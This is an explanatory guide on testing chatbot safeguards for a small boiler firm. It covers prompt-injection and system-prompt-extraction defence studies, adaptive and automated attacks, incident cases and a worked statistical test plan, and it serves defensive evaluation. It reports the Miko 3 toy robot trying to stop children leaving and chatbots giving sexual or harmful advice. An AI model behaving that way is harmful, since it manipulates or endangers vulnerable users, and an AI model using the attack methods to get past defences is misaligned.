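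A short test can make a weak defence look strong. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put secrets in a system prompt and tried to extract them. None of the defences that relied on a model had a critical leak, as the researchers defined it, in the first 250 tries, but all of them did within 3,000. Written security rules, much like the paragraph that Pellow's freelancer added, lasted about 490 tries.

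One defence in that study held for 15,000 tries. It was a fixed check, in ordinary code, that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. The researchers' scoring also looked for exact text, so the test could not have detected a secret that leaked in some other form. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences.

Another defence that held up is Progent, a layer of fixed rules that decides which actions an agent may take, whatever an attack gets the model to attempt. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found that Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2% in a static test. Their adaptive attack was no more successful, at 2.6%. They tested one weak model with one handmade adaptive attack, and they call the result a single small data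 point. Most similar defences have had no independent adaptive test.

Both defences enforce something a developer can write down in advance, such as a piece of text that must never appear or an action the agent must never take. Pellow could protect its appointment book in the same way. Neither defence would help the chatbot decide whether advice about a boiler is dangerous.

Filters can also work well as part of a stronger system. Anthropic had professional red-teamers attack the browser features of its Cowork product, with ten tries at each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 81 scenarios. With one layer checking incoming material and another checking the agent's actions, it failed in one, and Opus 5 failed in none. Opus 5's true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%. Anthropic is also a large developer testing its own safeguards. A small firm can buy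 a product that includes them but could not build them quickly itself.

*RAISED* (2026), a paper on another defence, shows how to report an inconclusive test. It claims robustness only against static attacks. It also reports an adaptive test in which the automated tester mostly failed to make any progress, but it does not count this as evidence of robustness. A supplier's statement that "our red team found nothing" calls for the same caution unless the team has shown that it can break something.

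### Whether small firms face skilled attackers

Most of these testers had advantages that a real attacker may lack. *The Attacker Moves Second* assumes plenty of computing power and tests whether anyone can break a defence, not how hard it is. Anthropic calls its own assumptions deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the system's details and risk detection when they keep trying. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes between people who simply type prompts, those who refine attacks over many queries, and outsiders who plant instructions in documents. Nearly all of Pellow's visitors will be in the first group.

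Cheap defences look better against weaker attackers. The October 2025 researchers still call filters useful, if limited, because they block some unsophisticated attacks. When Chen and colleagues replayed unaltered instructions found on live websites, the instructions worked on only 0.5% to 4% of tasks. That range may be too low, because a classifier or a set of pattern rules had selected the pages, so the collection would lack instructions that neither could recognise. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, discussed a personal assistant that a few written rules and a strong model had protected through 6,000 public attack attempts. He noted that this does not guarantee protection against a more sophisticated attacker, and still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

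The October 2025 competition gives mixed evidence on how well a cheap defence stops an ordinary person. On one version of Gemini, a defence called MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. On five of six models, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it. The participants who attempted the PromptGuard version may have been more skilled, so the filter did not necessarily cause the increase.

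The main reason to take skilled testers seriously is that small firms use the same products. Pellow's model and filter also serve many other businesses, and a weakness found at one may work at the rest, even if the attacker has never heard of Pellow. Someone with an account on the same platform can also practise there without Pellow's staff seeing it. Even on Pellow's own website, repeated attempts are more likely to be noticed only if somebody reads the transcripts.

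Different models also share weak spots. In Chen and colleagues' study, adaptive attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, on about 314 of 1,024 tasks. Attacks also succeeded against all six other models on 284 of those tasks. This suggests that switching models would remove fewer weaknesses than a buyer might hope. It doesn't show that one attack works on every model, because the testers searched for a separate attack on each.

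Skill is also becoming easier to automate. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that a stronger automated tester still succeeded against models that had looked robust in earlier tests. None of these studies measures how often attackers reuse a known weakness against small firms, but Pellow's most likely attacker is probably an unskilled person exploiting a weakness that a skilled person or a program has already found. How quickly the platform fixes newly discovered weaknesses may therefore matter more than its score on last year's list.

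### What a low static rate can support

A static test works well for measuring mistakes in ordinary use if its questions resemble the ones customers ask. A customer with a broken boiler isn't rewording questions to get past the filter, so the error rate on held-out warranty questions is a fair estimate of the error rate on similar questions from customers. A low attack success rate on harmful requests is not evidence that these mistakes are rare.

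A static rate supports a narrower claim about casual misuse. If 4% of familiar prompts succeeded in a test of the same model and settings, Pellow can expect about 4% of visitors who copy such a prompt from the web and try it once to succeed. If visitors try three times without learning from the refusals, the rate will be between 4%, if the same prompts fail every time, and about 12%, if the tries are independent. The estimate no longer holds once the platform changes the model or new prompts begin to circulate.

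When the concern is a determined attacker, a low static rate shows only that few of those prompts worked on that version on that day. A high rate is more useful, because a product that fails against well-known prompts will almost certainly fail against someone who keeps adapting. Pellow can therefore use the supplier's figure to reject a filter for the appointment book, but before claiming that the addresses are safe, it needs an adaptive test or a chatbot that cannot reach them.

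## Incidents in which a safety fix failed or was never retested

Only one of the five failures described here took technical skill to uncover. In the others, people chatted to a teddy bear, said goodbye to a toy robot, telephoned their doctor or asked a charity for help. The table sorts the cases by what went wrong with the safeguard, although some could fit more than one row.

| What went wrong | Product | Later outside test |
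|---|---|---|
| No known test in long conversations | Kumma, a talking bear | Better behaved |
| The safeguard covered a different harm | Miko 3, a toy robot | Same problem |
| The installation weakened the safeguard | Emma, an AI receptionist at doctors' surgeries; Eurostar's chatbot (large deployer) | None reported |
| A later change removed the safeguard | Tessa, an eating-disorder charity's chatbot | None reported; the charity withdrew it |

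### A bear that failed after ten minutes

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside. Its maker, FoloToy of Singapore, builds on other companies' models, as Pellow does, and the bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested it and two other talking toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. All three toys had safeguards meant to keep conversations suitable for children. Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that FoloToy told the group it used its own moderation system instead of OpenAI's filters.

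In short exchanges, Kumma's safeguard partly worked. When testers asked what cocaine was, the bear called it a harmful drug and changed the subject. But it told them where to find knives, pills and matches, sometimes while suggesting that they ask an adult. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up ones the testers had not mentioned. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions, but a child may well talk to the bear for more than ten minutes.

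OpenAI had publicly acknowledged this weakness in August 2025, three months before the toy report, when it said that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The other two toys performed better. Grok, a stuffed rocket from a company called Curio, refused to discuss weapons even in long conversations. Miko 3 usually did not retain one question when answering the next, so it avoided the problems of long conversations. This probably made it less engaging, but the protection did not depend on a filter recognising harmful content.

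The report came out on 13 November. According to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy stopped selling the bear, Kumma. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* describes an internal safety audit, tighter limits on topics, and new safeguards in the online system that controls the toy. Less than two weeks after the suspension, Kumma was on sale again, running on OpenAI's newer GPT-5 models. The consumer group retested it and found it "better behaved". According to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, the bear no longer explained how to light a match or what "kink" meant.

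Kumma is the only one of the five products that outsiders are known to have tested before and after a repair, and the second result is evidence that the repair worked. But the first report had already publicised the questions about matches and kink, so FoloToy could have fixed those answers without improving others. The company had also changed the model and the safeguards at about the same time, and the retest cannot separate their effects. That matters because owners had been able to choose among several models, and the most detailed instructions for lighting a match came from one made by Mistral, not OpenAI. FoloToy says that its rules now apply whichever model is running. Testing the bear with each available model would check that claim and show whether switching to a cheaper model later could bring the problem back.

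FoloToy's first failure is evidence of weak protection, but there is little evidence that the company had believed itself well protected. Murray and colleagues noted that its website, unlike some competitors', made no claim of robust safeguards. After the retest, the company called the result "meaningful external validation" but also promised to keep testing.

In December 2025 the consumer group reported that a toy rabbit from another company, Alilo, also discussed sexual topics. It did so after about twenty minutes, compared with ten for Kumma.

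### A safeguard for a different harm

Miko 3 passed most of the tests that Kumma failed. When testers raised mature subjects, it usually suggested asking a grown-up. But when they told it they were leaving, it sometimes objected. Once, it showed a frightened expression and shook from side to side. When a tester wanted to go and play with friends, it started a music video. Landymore reports that in the December tests the robot again shivered as if dismayed and encouraged the user to take it along.

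A filter for sexual or violent content would not block a sentence such as "I really enjoy being with you," which contains neither. The possible harm lies in how the toy responds when a young child tries to stop playing. Such a filter would also have missed the Air Canada chatbot's misstatement of a bereavement policy, for which a tribunal held the airline responsible.

Walmart and Target both stock Miko 3, so its maker is probably not a small deployer. It is also unclear whether the company regarded the behaviour as a fault, because Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the company had intended the music video to keep children playing. Parents who took the robot's caution about sex and drugs as a sign of general safety would have been mistaken, but there is no evidence that the company made that mistake.

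### Safeguards weakened by their installation

In a case reported in 2026, a 71-year-old woman recovering from a stroke tried five times to book an appointment at her surgery in South Yorkshire. An AI receptionist called Emma could not understand her, and she moved to another practice. According to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*, Emma also asked her to turn off speakerphone, which she relied on because the stroke had affected her right side and left her with one hand to use the phone. The surgery has since withdrawn the system.

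Emma makes no medical decisions. It asks why the patient is calling, writes down the answers and sends them to the surgery, where a member of staff reads them and decides what to do. This review protects against bad decisions only if Emma has produced a usable message. Callers whom Emma can't understand need to speak to a person. The developer, QuantumLoopAI, says callers can ask for a member of staff at any time, but Emma may not understand that request either.

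How easily a caller reaches a person also depends on the surgery. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), from a local patients' watchdog, examined Emma and similar systems across South Yorkshire. Each surgery can set how many times a caller must ask for a person and which phrases trigger an immediate transfer. It can also keep a list of phone numbers that always go straight to reception, which avoids speech recognition. Hardly any patients knew about the list, and some surgeries accepted requests to join it only by email or online form. Callers who said they had no smartphone or internet access reached a person automatically only if the surgery had arranged it, and most surgeries had never thought to check whether they did.

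One of Emma's safeguards made access harder. When the system can't make out a word, it may ask the caller to spell it using the phonetic alphabet, so that a misheard medicine name doesn't lead to the wrong drug. This is a sound reason, but most people can't spell their medicines, and callers with strong local accents or names uncommon in English are the most likely to be asked.

Results varied a good deal between surgeries using the same kind of product. Of the four that Healthwatch Doncaster describes most fully, two kept their systems and two turned them off. The watchdog attributes much of the difference to whether somebody reads the system's output, reports its errors and checks that each correction has worked. It considers this a full-time job, and few firms of Pellow's size could spare anyone to do it. One practice manager said the money spent on Emma would pay for a full-time employee.

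At one surgery that later gave up on Emma, patients who could not use it started queuing outside before opening time and took the day's appointments while callers were still answering its questions. The surgery responded by ending same-day booking in person, which removed the one route that had worked for patients who struggled with the phone. It did this to be fair to callers, although dropping another safeguard is part of false assurance. The surgery had adopted Emma because it could not recruit enough receptionists, and nothing suggests it had much faith in the system by then.

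#### A surgery that did test

In *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!*, Cellan-Jones describes how his London surgery took more care than most in introducing Emma, an AI phone system. The surgery consulted other practices that had succeeded with Emma, set up a trial phone number and trained its staff. At first the system ended the 8 a.m. rush of calls. But it wrote one patient's name, Peter, as "Pizza", and it did not ask callers requesting medication which one they needed. Patients grew frustrated and learned how to get past it to a receptionist, so the queues returned. The surgery decided to end the contract.

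A senior doctor there said that Emma was "not functioning to the extent that we expected". This is direct evidence that a small organisation overestimated a product's usefulness, rather than its safety. The surgery also noticed the problem and acted on it, which makes the case weaker evidence of false assurance. The trial may have missed the problem because staff calling a test number know what to say to the system and have no reason to lose patience with it.

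A practice still needs this sort of local check even if a product has passed official assessments, because those assessments do not cover the transfer settings the practice chooses. QuantumLoopAI lists Emma on a government purchasing site as having passed NHS assessments, including one for clinical safety. NHS North East London (2026) still tells every practice to carry out its own safety assurance before using an AI receptionist.

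There is no public record of what staff at the stroke patient's surgery believed about Emma. The case shows only that the route to a human did not work for the patient.

#### A large deployer with the same kind of fault

Pen Test Partners, a security company, reported several weaknesses in the customer chatbot of Eurostar, the cross-Channel train operator, under Eurostar's disclosure policy. The guardrails looked solid, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, but the surrounding software did not apply its checks consistently. A better filter would not have solved that. Eurostar is a large deployer, but a similar fault could easily occur in a small firm's chatbot. Pellow's freelancer could make the same kind of mistake when connecting a good filter.

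City AM reports that the flaws have been fixed, while Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws* says the company patched some of them. Without a published retest, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The stakes were fairly low. Eurostar says the chatbot never had access to customer accounts, and the blogger mldangelo points out that the testers themselves wrote that the problems "weren't desperately serious".

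The newspaper City AM warns that chatbots of this kind could create a false sense of security. This general warning about the technology isn't evidence of what Eurostar's staff believed. If Eurostar kept the chatbot away from customer accounts, as it says, it was not relying on the guardrails alone.

### A safeguard removed after the tests

Tessa, a chatbot offered by the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had the strictest safeguard of the five products because it could give only prewritten replies. "By design, it couldn't go off the rails," said Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of its creators, in an interview carried by WCBU (2023). Her team had tested and studied the version with prewritten replies.

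Cass, the company that operated Tessa, then added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to compose new replies. Its chief executive said this happened in 2022 as part of a systems upgrade. In May 2023, people trying the chatbot received weight-loss advice that could harm anyone with an eating disorder. Morris (2023) reported in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* that NEDA took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing that it would replace the human staff of its helpline. NEDA and Cass both apologised.

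The original tests may have been excellent, but they covered a version of Tessa that could only give prewritten answers, and the version the public used in 2023 could generate new ones. Repeating even a few of the tests after the upgrade might have exposed the difference. Prewritten answers were part of Tessa's design rather than a fix added later, but small firms can have the same problem. If Pellow uses approved text for questions about gas leaks, it needs to know whether its platform can replace that text without notice.

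This case comes closest to meeting all three conditions for false assurance. NEDA's chief executive said the charity "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them, according to Michigan Public (2023). If that is accurate, NEDA believed a restriction was still in place after it had been removed, and would have acted differently had it known. It was also relying more heavily on Tessa at the time. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that nearly 70,000 people had used the human helpline the year before.

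Some doubt remains because the statement came after the harm was public, when NEDA had good reason to distance itself from the upgrade. Cass's chief executive says the change was part of the charity's contract. Even if NEDA had known about the new feature, it might still have closed the helpline and offered something else instead of Tessa.

### What incident records leave out

Public databases collect cases like these, largely from press reports. *Whose Risks Count?*, cited earlier, covers 1,901 incidents. A well-documented incident proves that a particular failure can happen and often explains how, but even thousands of incidents don't show how common that failure is, because the databases don't count the deployments in which nothing went wrong.

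About 2,500 people had used Tessa, but outsiders could not tell how many received harmful advice, as Gizmodo reported. Likewise, in the stroke patient's case, Corbeels (2026) notes in *AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses* that the available reporting does not establish how often similar failures occurred.

Comparing the number of incidents with and without a safeguard can mislead. Suppose 10,000 small firms run chatbots with a filter and 1% of them have a serious failure that is recorded in an incident database, while 1,000 firms run chatbots without a filter and 4% have such a failure. The database would hold 100 failures with a filter and 40 without. Someone counting entries might conclude that filters are dangerous, although in this invented example the failure rate is only a quarter as high among firms that use them. Even the difference in rates would not prove that filters prevent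 failures, since firms that install them may be more careful in other ways.

Records omit the harms that a safeguard prevents and many of those it fails to prevent. Healthwatch Doncaster describes a patient in serious pain who rang for a same-day appointment. The system kept failing to understand her and eventually told her to go to A&E, the hospital emergency department, and she hung up in tears. The surgery's figures included this as an answered call. Patients who gave up and moved to another practice didn't appear in its complaints. QuantumLoopAI advertises in its listing that Emma answers every call instantly with "zero missed patient contact", which may be true if calls like this one count as answered. The supplier also claims that more than 90% of patients report an improvement, but that result depends on whether the survey reached people who had given up.

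Some errors are also much easier to notice than others. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that the tool's errors led to one patient being mistakenly invited to diabetes screening. An unexpected invitation is likely to prompt a question, but a false diagnosis that sits in a medical record for years without prompting a letter may never be reported as an incident.

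News coverage also favors incidents at well-known companies. Eurostar's weaknesses were minor by the testers' account, but at least two news outlets covered them because millions of people know the company. A comparable fault at Pellow would probably not reach even the local paper. Databases built from the news therefore contain too few small deployers, and a low count for such firms does not show that they have few incidents. Murray and colleagues warn that toy recall numbers, too, do not necessarily reflect how safe toys are, because they also depend on enforcement, who reports incidents and whether companies cooperate.

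Tests can measure how often safeguards fail because they count acceptable answers as well as unsuitable ones. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tested AI toys that all had safeguards and judged 27% of their outputs unsuitable for children. That rate depends on the questions the testers chose, so it may differ when a child plays with the toy normally.

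Incident reports are also poor evidence of what deployers believed, because they usually begin when something goes wrong and few record what the deployer expected beforehand. Later statements are hard to interpret, since an organisation in trouble may claim that its supplier misled it rather than admit that it accepted the risk.

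## Designing and running the smallest useful test

Neither a supplier's figure nor an incident database gives the failure rate of Pellow's own chatbot. A small test can give a rough estimate. It would take a firm of twelve about four working days of staff time, or a day and a half if it tests only its most serious harm. The procedure has ten steps:

1. Name the harms that matter.
2. Set a tolerable rate for each one.
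3. Write test cases from real use.
4. Hold most of them out until the final test.
5. Add harmless questions that look risky.
6. Run every held-out case on the whole product, without the fix and then with it.
7. Have a person check the scores.
8. Decide whether to launch, hand some questions to a person or narrow the service.
9. Record the set-up, the results and the decision.
10. Test again after any change to the model, instructions, connected tools or data.

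### Harms and tolerable rates

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes how CREX, a start-up whose software reports hotels' carbon emissions, did not know where to begin testing. CREX listed the common uses of its product and asked what could go wrong in each. It put wrong emissions figures first, followed by customers manipulating the results and leaks of company data.

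The same exercise at Pellow gives a list of three main harms: dangerous advice about gas or safety devices, wrong answers about the warranty, and refusals of reasonable questions. Disclosing customers' addresses would be a fourth if the freelancer had not already limited what the chatbot can see to free appointment slots.

IMDA advises firms to set the pass mark before testing, so that nobody moves it to fit the results, and to document any later change. For severe or illegal content, it recommends a pass mark of no failures. For other harms, a firm can compare the product with an earlier version, the underlying model or a person doing the same job. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses.

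A percentage means little until the firm knows how many risky conversations it will have. Suppose Pellow has 10,000 conversations in a busy winter month, and 50 of them concern gas safety or safety devices. A chatbot that handled 95% of those safely would still give two or three dangerous answers.

A tolerable rate is easier to set by first choosing a tolerable number of bad answers. The owner wants no dangerous gas advice at all, but no test can establish that, so the owner settles on an expected rate of no more than one such answer a year. If every month were as busy as the winter one, Pellow would have 600 conversations about gas a year, so the tolerable rate would be 1 in 600, or about 0.17%. For warranty questions, the owner guesses that office staff get about one in twenty wrong, and accepts the same rate, 5%. For harmless questions that look risky, the owner accepts a refusal rate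 of up to 10%.

The owner also has to decide how sure to be that the true rate is below the limit. For severe harms, even the highest rate consistent with the test result should be below the limit. For errors that are easy to correct, a measured rate below the limit is usually enough.

### Writing the cases

The best test cases are real customer questions. Pellow has transcripts from its trial, three years of emails and the office staff's notes of phone calls. Somebody should pick out all the messages about gas safety and take a random sample, because the ones staff remember are probably unusual. If there are too few, IMDA suggests using a small set of real examples to generate more. One of Pellow's engineers should check any that a model writes.

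Each case needs an expected result, written before the test. For a customer who smells gas, it might be "must give the emergency number, must not suggest a reset". A yes-or-no rule like this is easier to apply consistently than a five-point scale.

Pellow writes 360 cases. The freelancer uses 60 of them to adjust the instructions and the filter, and doesn't see the other 300 until the final test. Han and Takahashi use about 60% of their prompts to compute their repair and keep 40% for testing. Pellow needs a smaller share for tuning because the freelancer is only editing a paragraph and choosing a setting. If the freelancer rewrites the instructions to deal with a held-out case that failed, that case becomes a tuning case, and Pellow needs a new one to replace it.

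The held-out cases are 100 about gas and safety devices, 100 about the warranty and 100 harmless look-alikes, such as which battery a carbon monoxide alarm takes or how to turn off the gas before a holiday. The public collection XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, but most have nothing to do with boilers. As IMDA points out, an app with a narrow purpose may be right to decline off-topic questions, so refusing them would not show that the filter was too strict.

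The tester should enter the cases on the web page customers use, with the manuals, filter and fallback message all in place, to catch any mistakes in how the freelancer connected them.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose the chatbot gives bad answers to a share *p* of risky questions. The chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 cases, that chance falls to about 5% when *p* is 3%. A clean result would be unlikely if the true rate were higher than that, so 3% is called the 95% upper bound. For other numbers of cases, the bound is roughly

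3 / *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound rises if some cases fail:

| Independent cases | Upper bound with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 50 | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

The usual textbook error bar doesn't work here. It depends on √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the measured rate, so it is zero when no case fails, which implies that the chatbot never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, suit benchmarks with thousands of examples but are inadequate for small, specialised ones.

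IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. It offers these numbers as good practice and does not derive them from a margin of error. As the table shows, a test of 30 prompts with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of almost one in ten. The kit's figure for very rare failures is also too low. It gives roughly 10,000 prompts for detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence, but the formula gives about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only 63%.

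Requiring a clean result also rejects some fairly good chatbots. One with a true failure rate of 1% has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 cases. If that happens, the firm should read the failure and judge how serious it is, not just rerun the test until the chatbot passes.

#### Limits of the bound

The bound applies only to requests like those in the sample. Pellow's cases come mostly from emails, and a customer typing on a phone at midnight with no heating may write differently. The sample also has no requests from determined attackers, who can make many attempts at the same goal.

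The cases must also be independent. If Pellow wrote 20 questions and reworded each one five ways, it would have 100 prompts but perhaps little more information than 20 questions would give. In the worst case, where all five versions of a question always pass or fail together, the upper bound after a clean result would be 14% instead of 3%.

Language models can answer the same question differently each time. A case that goes wrong one time in five will pass a single run 80% of the time, but will pass three runs in a row only 51% of the time. Pellow should therefore run the gas cases twice more with the fix on, and count any failure. Three runs of the same 100 cases still test only 100 cases, so they don't lower the bound to 1%.

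### Comparing results before and after the fix

The freelancer runs all 300 held-out cases twice, first without the new paragraph or the filter, then with both. The results in this example are invented.

| 100 held-out cases of each kind | Bad without fix | Bad with fix | Corrected | Newly bad | Chance of so uneven a split by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas and safety devices | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.4% |
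| Warranty | 12 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 4% |
| Harmless look-alikes (bad = refused) | 2 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 4% |

Using the same cases before and after the fix makes the comparison more informative. If 5 out of 100 cases failed before the fix and 5 failed after it, the fix might have changed nothing, or it might have corrected 5 failures and caused 5 others. Only a case-by-case comparison can show which happened.

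The last column uses only the cases whose result changed. If the fix made no difference on average, each of them would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like the toss of a coin. Twelve warranty cases changed, ten for the better. The chance of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² ≈ 4%,

where 1, 12 and 66 are the numbers of ways to choose zero, one and two cases from twelve. Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test.

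The fix probably helped with warranty questions and almost certainly with gas questions, but it also seems to have made the chatbot refuse more harmless questions. The freelancer can rerun the cases with only the paragraph or only the filter to find out which part is responsible. IMDA recommends removing one component at a time like this. If the paragraph alone prevents the dangerous answers, Pellow may be able to switch off the filter and refuse fewer customers.

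### Checking the scores

With a test this small, people can read every answer, and a gas engineer should score those about gas. The answers should be shuffled so that the engineer doesn't know which came from the version with the fix. If a judge model has also scored them, the engineer shouldn't see its verdicts before scoring. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which examines AI recommendations of items missing from a catalogue, used a labelling form that displayed the judge's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this biases the person labelling towards agreeing with the judge.

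A judge model becomes more useful when Pellow wants to repeat the test often. Correcting for its errors requires two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly bad answers that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. The observed rate of bad answers combines correct flags with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

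*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges this to give

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 6% of answers. The true rate of bad answers is then (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 5%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 51 are bad, and the judge flags 41 of them, along with 19 of the 949 acceptable ones.

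Nobody knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity in advance, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a calibration set, a collection of answers that people have also labelled, and adds a confidence interval to the corrected rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for GPT-5.4, which judged whether items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 87%) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (a specificity of 97%).

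If a judge performed this well on Pellow's answers, an observed rate of 6% would imply a true rate of about 3.3%. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The true rate could therefore be close to zero or close to 6%, even with a calibration set more than half the size of Pellow's whole test.

The correction works worst when failures are rare, as a firm hopes they will be after a fix. If the first judge flagged only 1% of answers, the formula would give a true failure rate of −1.3%, because a judge with 98% specificity wrongly flags 2% of a flawless chatbot's answers. The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the formula's denominator is then close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity estimate rested on only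 three labelled items, and three of the four rates corrected with it fell below zero.

Pellow would face a similar shortage, because a good chatbot gives few bad answers to check the judge on. Pellow could use the failures from the version without the fix and have an engineer write more. It should also check the judge separately on answers from the fixed version. One calibration works for both versions only if the judge makes the same errors on each, and a filter that changes the style of the replies may change those errors.

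Using the judge for sorting is simpler for a small firm. A person reads every answer the judge flags, which removes the false alarms, and a random sample of those it passes. The judge can still miss failures, but this is a smaller problem. If it catches 80% of bad answers and the person finds none among those it flags in a 100-case test, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3% to about 3.7%.

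A before-and-after comparison depends on the verdict for each case, as well as the overall rate. The judge in the recommender study made 24 errors, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other. Because these partly cancelled out, they shifted the overall rate by only four percentage points, which might be acceptable if only the average mattered.

### Pellow's decision

The chatbot gave no dangerous answers to the 100 gas cases, so the upper bound on its rate of dangerous answers is 3%. At that rate, the busy winter month with 50 risky conversations would average 1.5 dangerous answers. A year of such months would average 18, far above the owner's limit of one.

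Pellow may see far fewer than 18, because the true rate may be well under 1%, but the test is too small to show it. To bring the upper bound down to the owner's limit, Pellow would need about 1,800 independent cases without a failure, and its archive may not contain that many. The number of risky conversations is also uncertain. If somebody estimated it by finding five in 1,000 random transcripts, the true number could be between about 16 and 116 in 10,000.

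Launching as planned would therefore mean accepting a risk that the owner has already ruled out. Pellow could instead limit the chatbot to the warranty and appointments, with no fault codes or safety questions. That is the safest choice, but fault codes are probably one of the main reasons customers use the chatbot.

The third option is *human handover*. When a message contains words connected with gas, carbon monoxide or safety devices, a simple rule replies with approved text, the emergency number and the office phone number, and the language model never answers. Suppose the rule catches 96 of the 100 held-out gas cases. About 24 of the 600 risky conversations a year would then still reach the model, which would give 0.7 dangerous answers a year at a 3% failure rate. If the rule really missed 9%, the upper bound for 4 misses in 100, the model would give 1.6. The missed messages may also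 be unusually worded and harder for the model to answer well.

Handover reduces the possible harm far more than a larger test could, though it does not quite prove that Pellow meets the limit. But the rule will also catch harmless messages. If it catches 250 of those in the busy month, the office can expect up to ten extra calls a day. Outside office hours, customers will get only the approved text.

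The warranty result is easier to accept. The measured error rate of 4% is below the 5% limit, although the upper bound is 9%. If the true rate is 4%, getting that bound under 5% would take more than 1,000 cases. Staff can correct a wrong warranty answer, so Pellow can launch this part with a link to the written terms beside each answer, then score another 100 questions from real transcripts after the first month.

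The refusal rate for harmless questions that resemble harmful ones rose to 9%, just within the limit. These questions are deliberately difficult, so the rate for ordinary questions should be lower.

The owner chooses handover for gas and launches the rest. The owner should also list the safeguards that must stay, including the evening transcript reviews. Someone should save a dated record with the model version, the full system prompt, the filter setting, the list of documents, every case and answer, and the names of the people who scored them. The record should also include the owner's guess of the failure rate, written before the test.

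### Time and cost

These are rough estimates for a firm that already has emails or transcripts to draw on. The small test covers only gas safety cases and harmless look-alikes, with 50 held-out cases of each. If it finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for each type is 6%.

| Task | Full test | Small test |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on harms and limits | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Write cases, at two minutes each | 12 hours (360 cases) | 4 hours (120 cases) |
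| Set up and run the test | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Read answers, at 45 seconds each | 10 hours (800 answers) | 2.5 hours (200 answers) |
| Second opinion on doubtful answers | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Decide and record | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Total | 32 hours | 11.5 hours |

Running the model costs much less than paying the staff. The full test, including the tuning runs, needs about 1,000 answers. If the model reads 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of instructions, manual pages and conversation for each answer and writes 400, the total is $30 at an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. A judge model that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 100 for each answer would add $7.50. Prices vary between models and change often, so a firm should use its own platform's rates, but even at ten times these prices the total would be under $400.

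Whether to run the full test therefore depends mostly on staff time. A firm that can spare only a day and a half should run the small one and rely more on handover for anything serious. Later tests will take less time because most of the cases already exist.

### When to test again

A result applies to the version that the firm tested. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after significant changes, including a new model, system prompt, feature or connection to another system. Feedback from users may call for new cases, and a smaller set is enough for routine reviews. For Pellow, that might look like this:

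| Event | What to run |
|---|---|
| The platform changes the model, or Pellow fine-tunes or repairs one | All cases |
| Someone edits the system prompt or changes the filter's threshold | All cases |
| New manuals or warranty terms | Cases on those documents, with updated expected answers, plus the gas cases |
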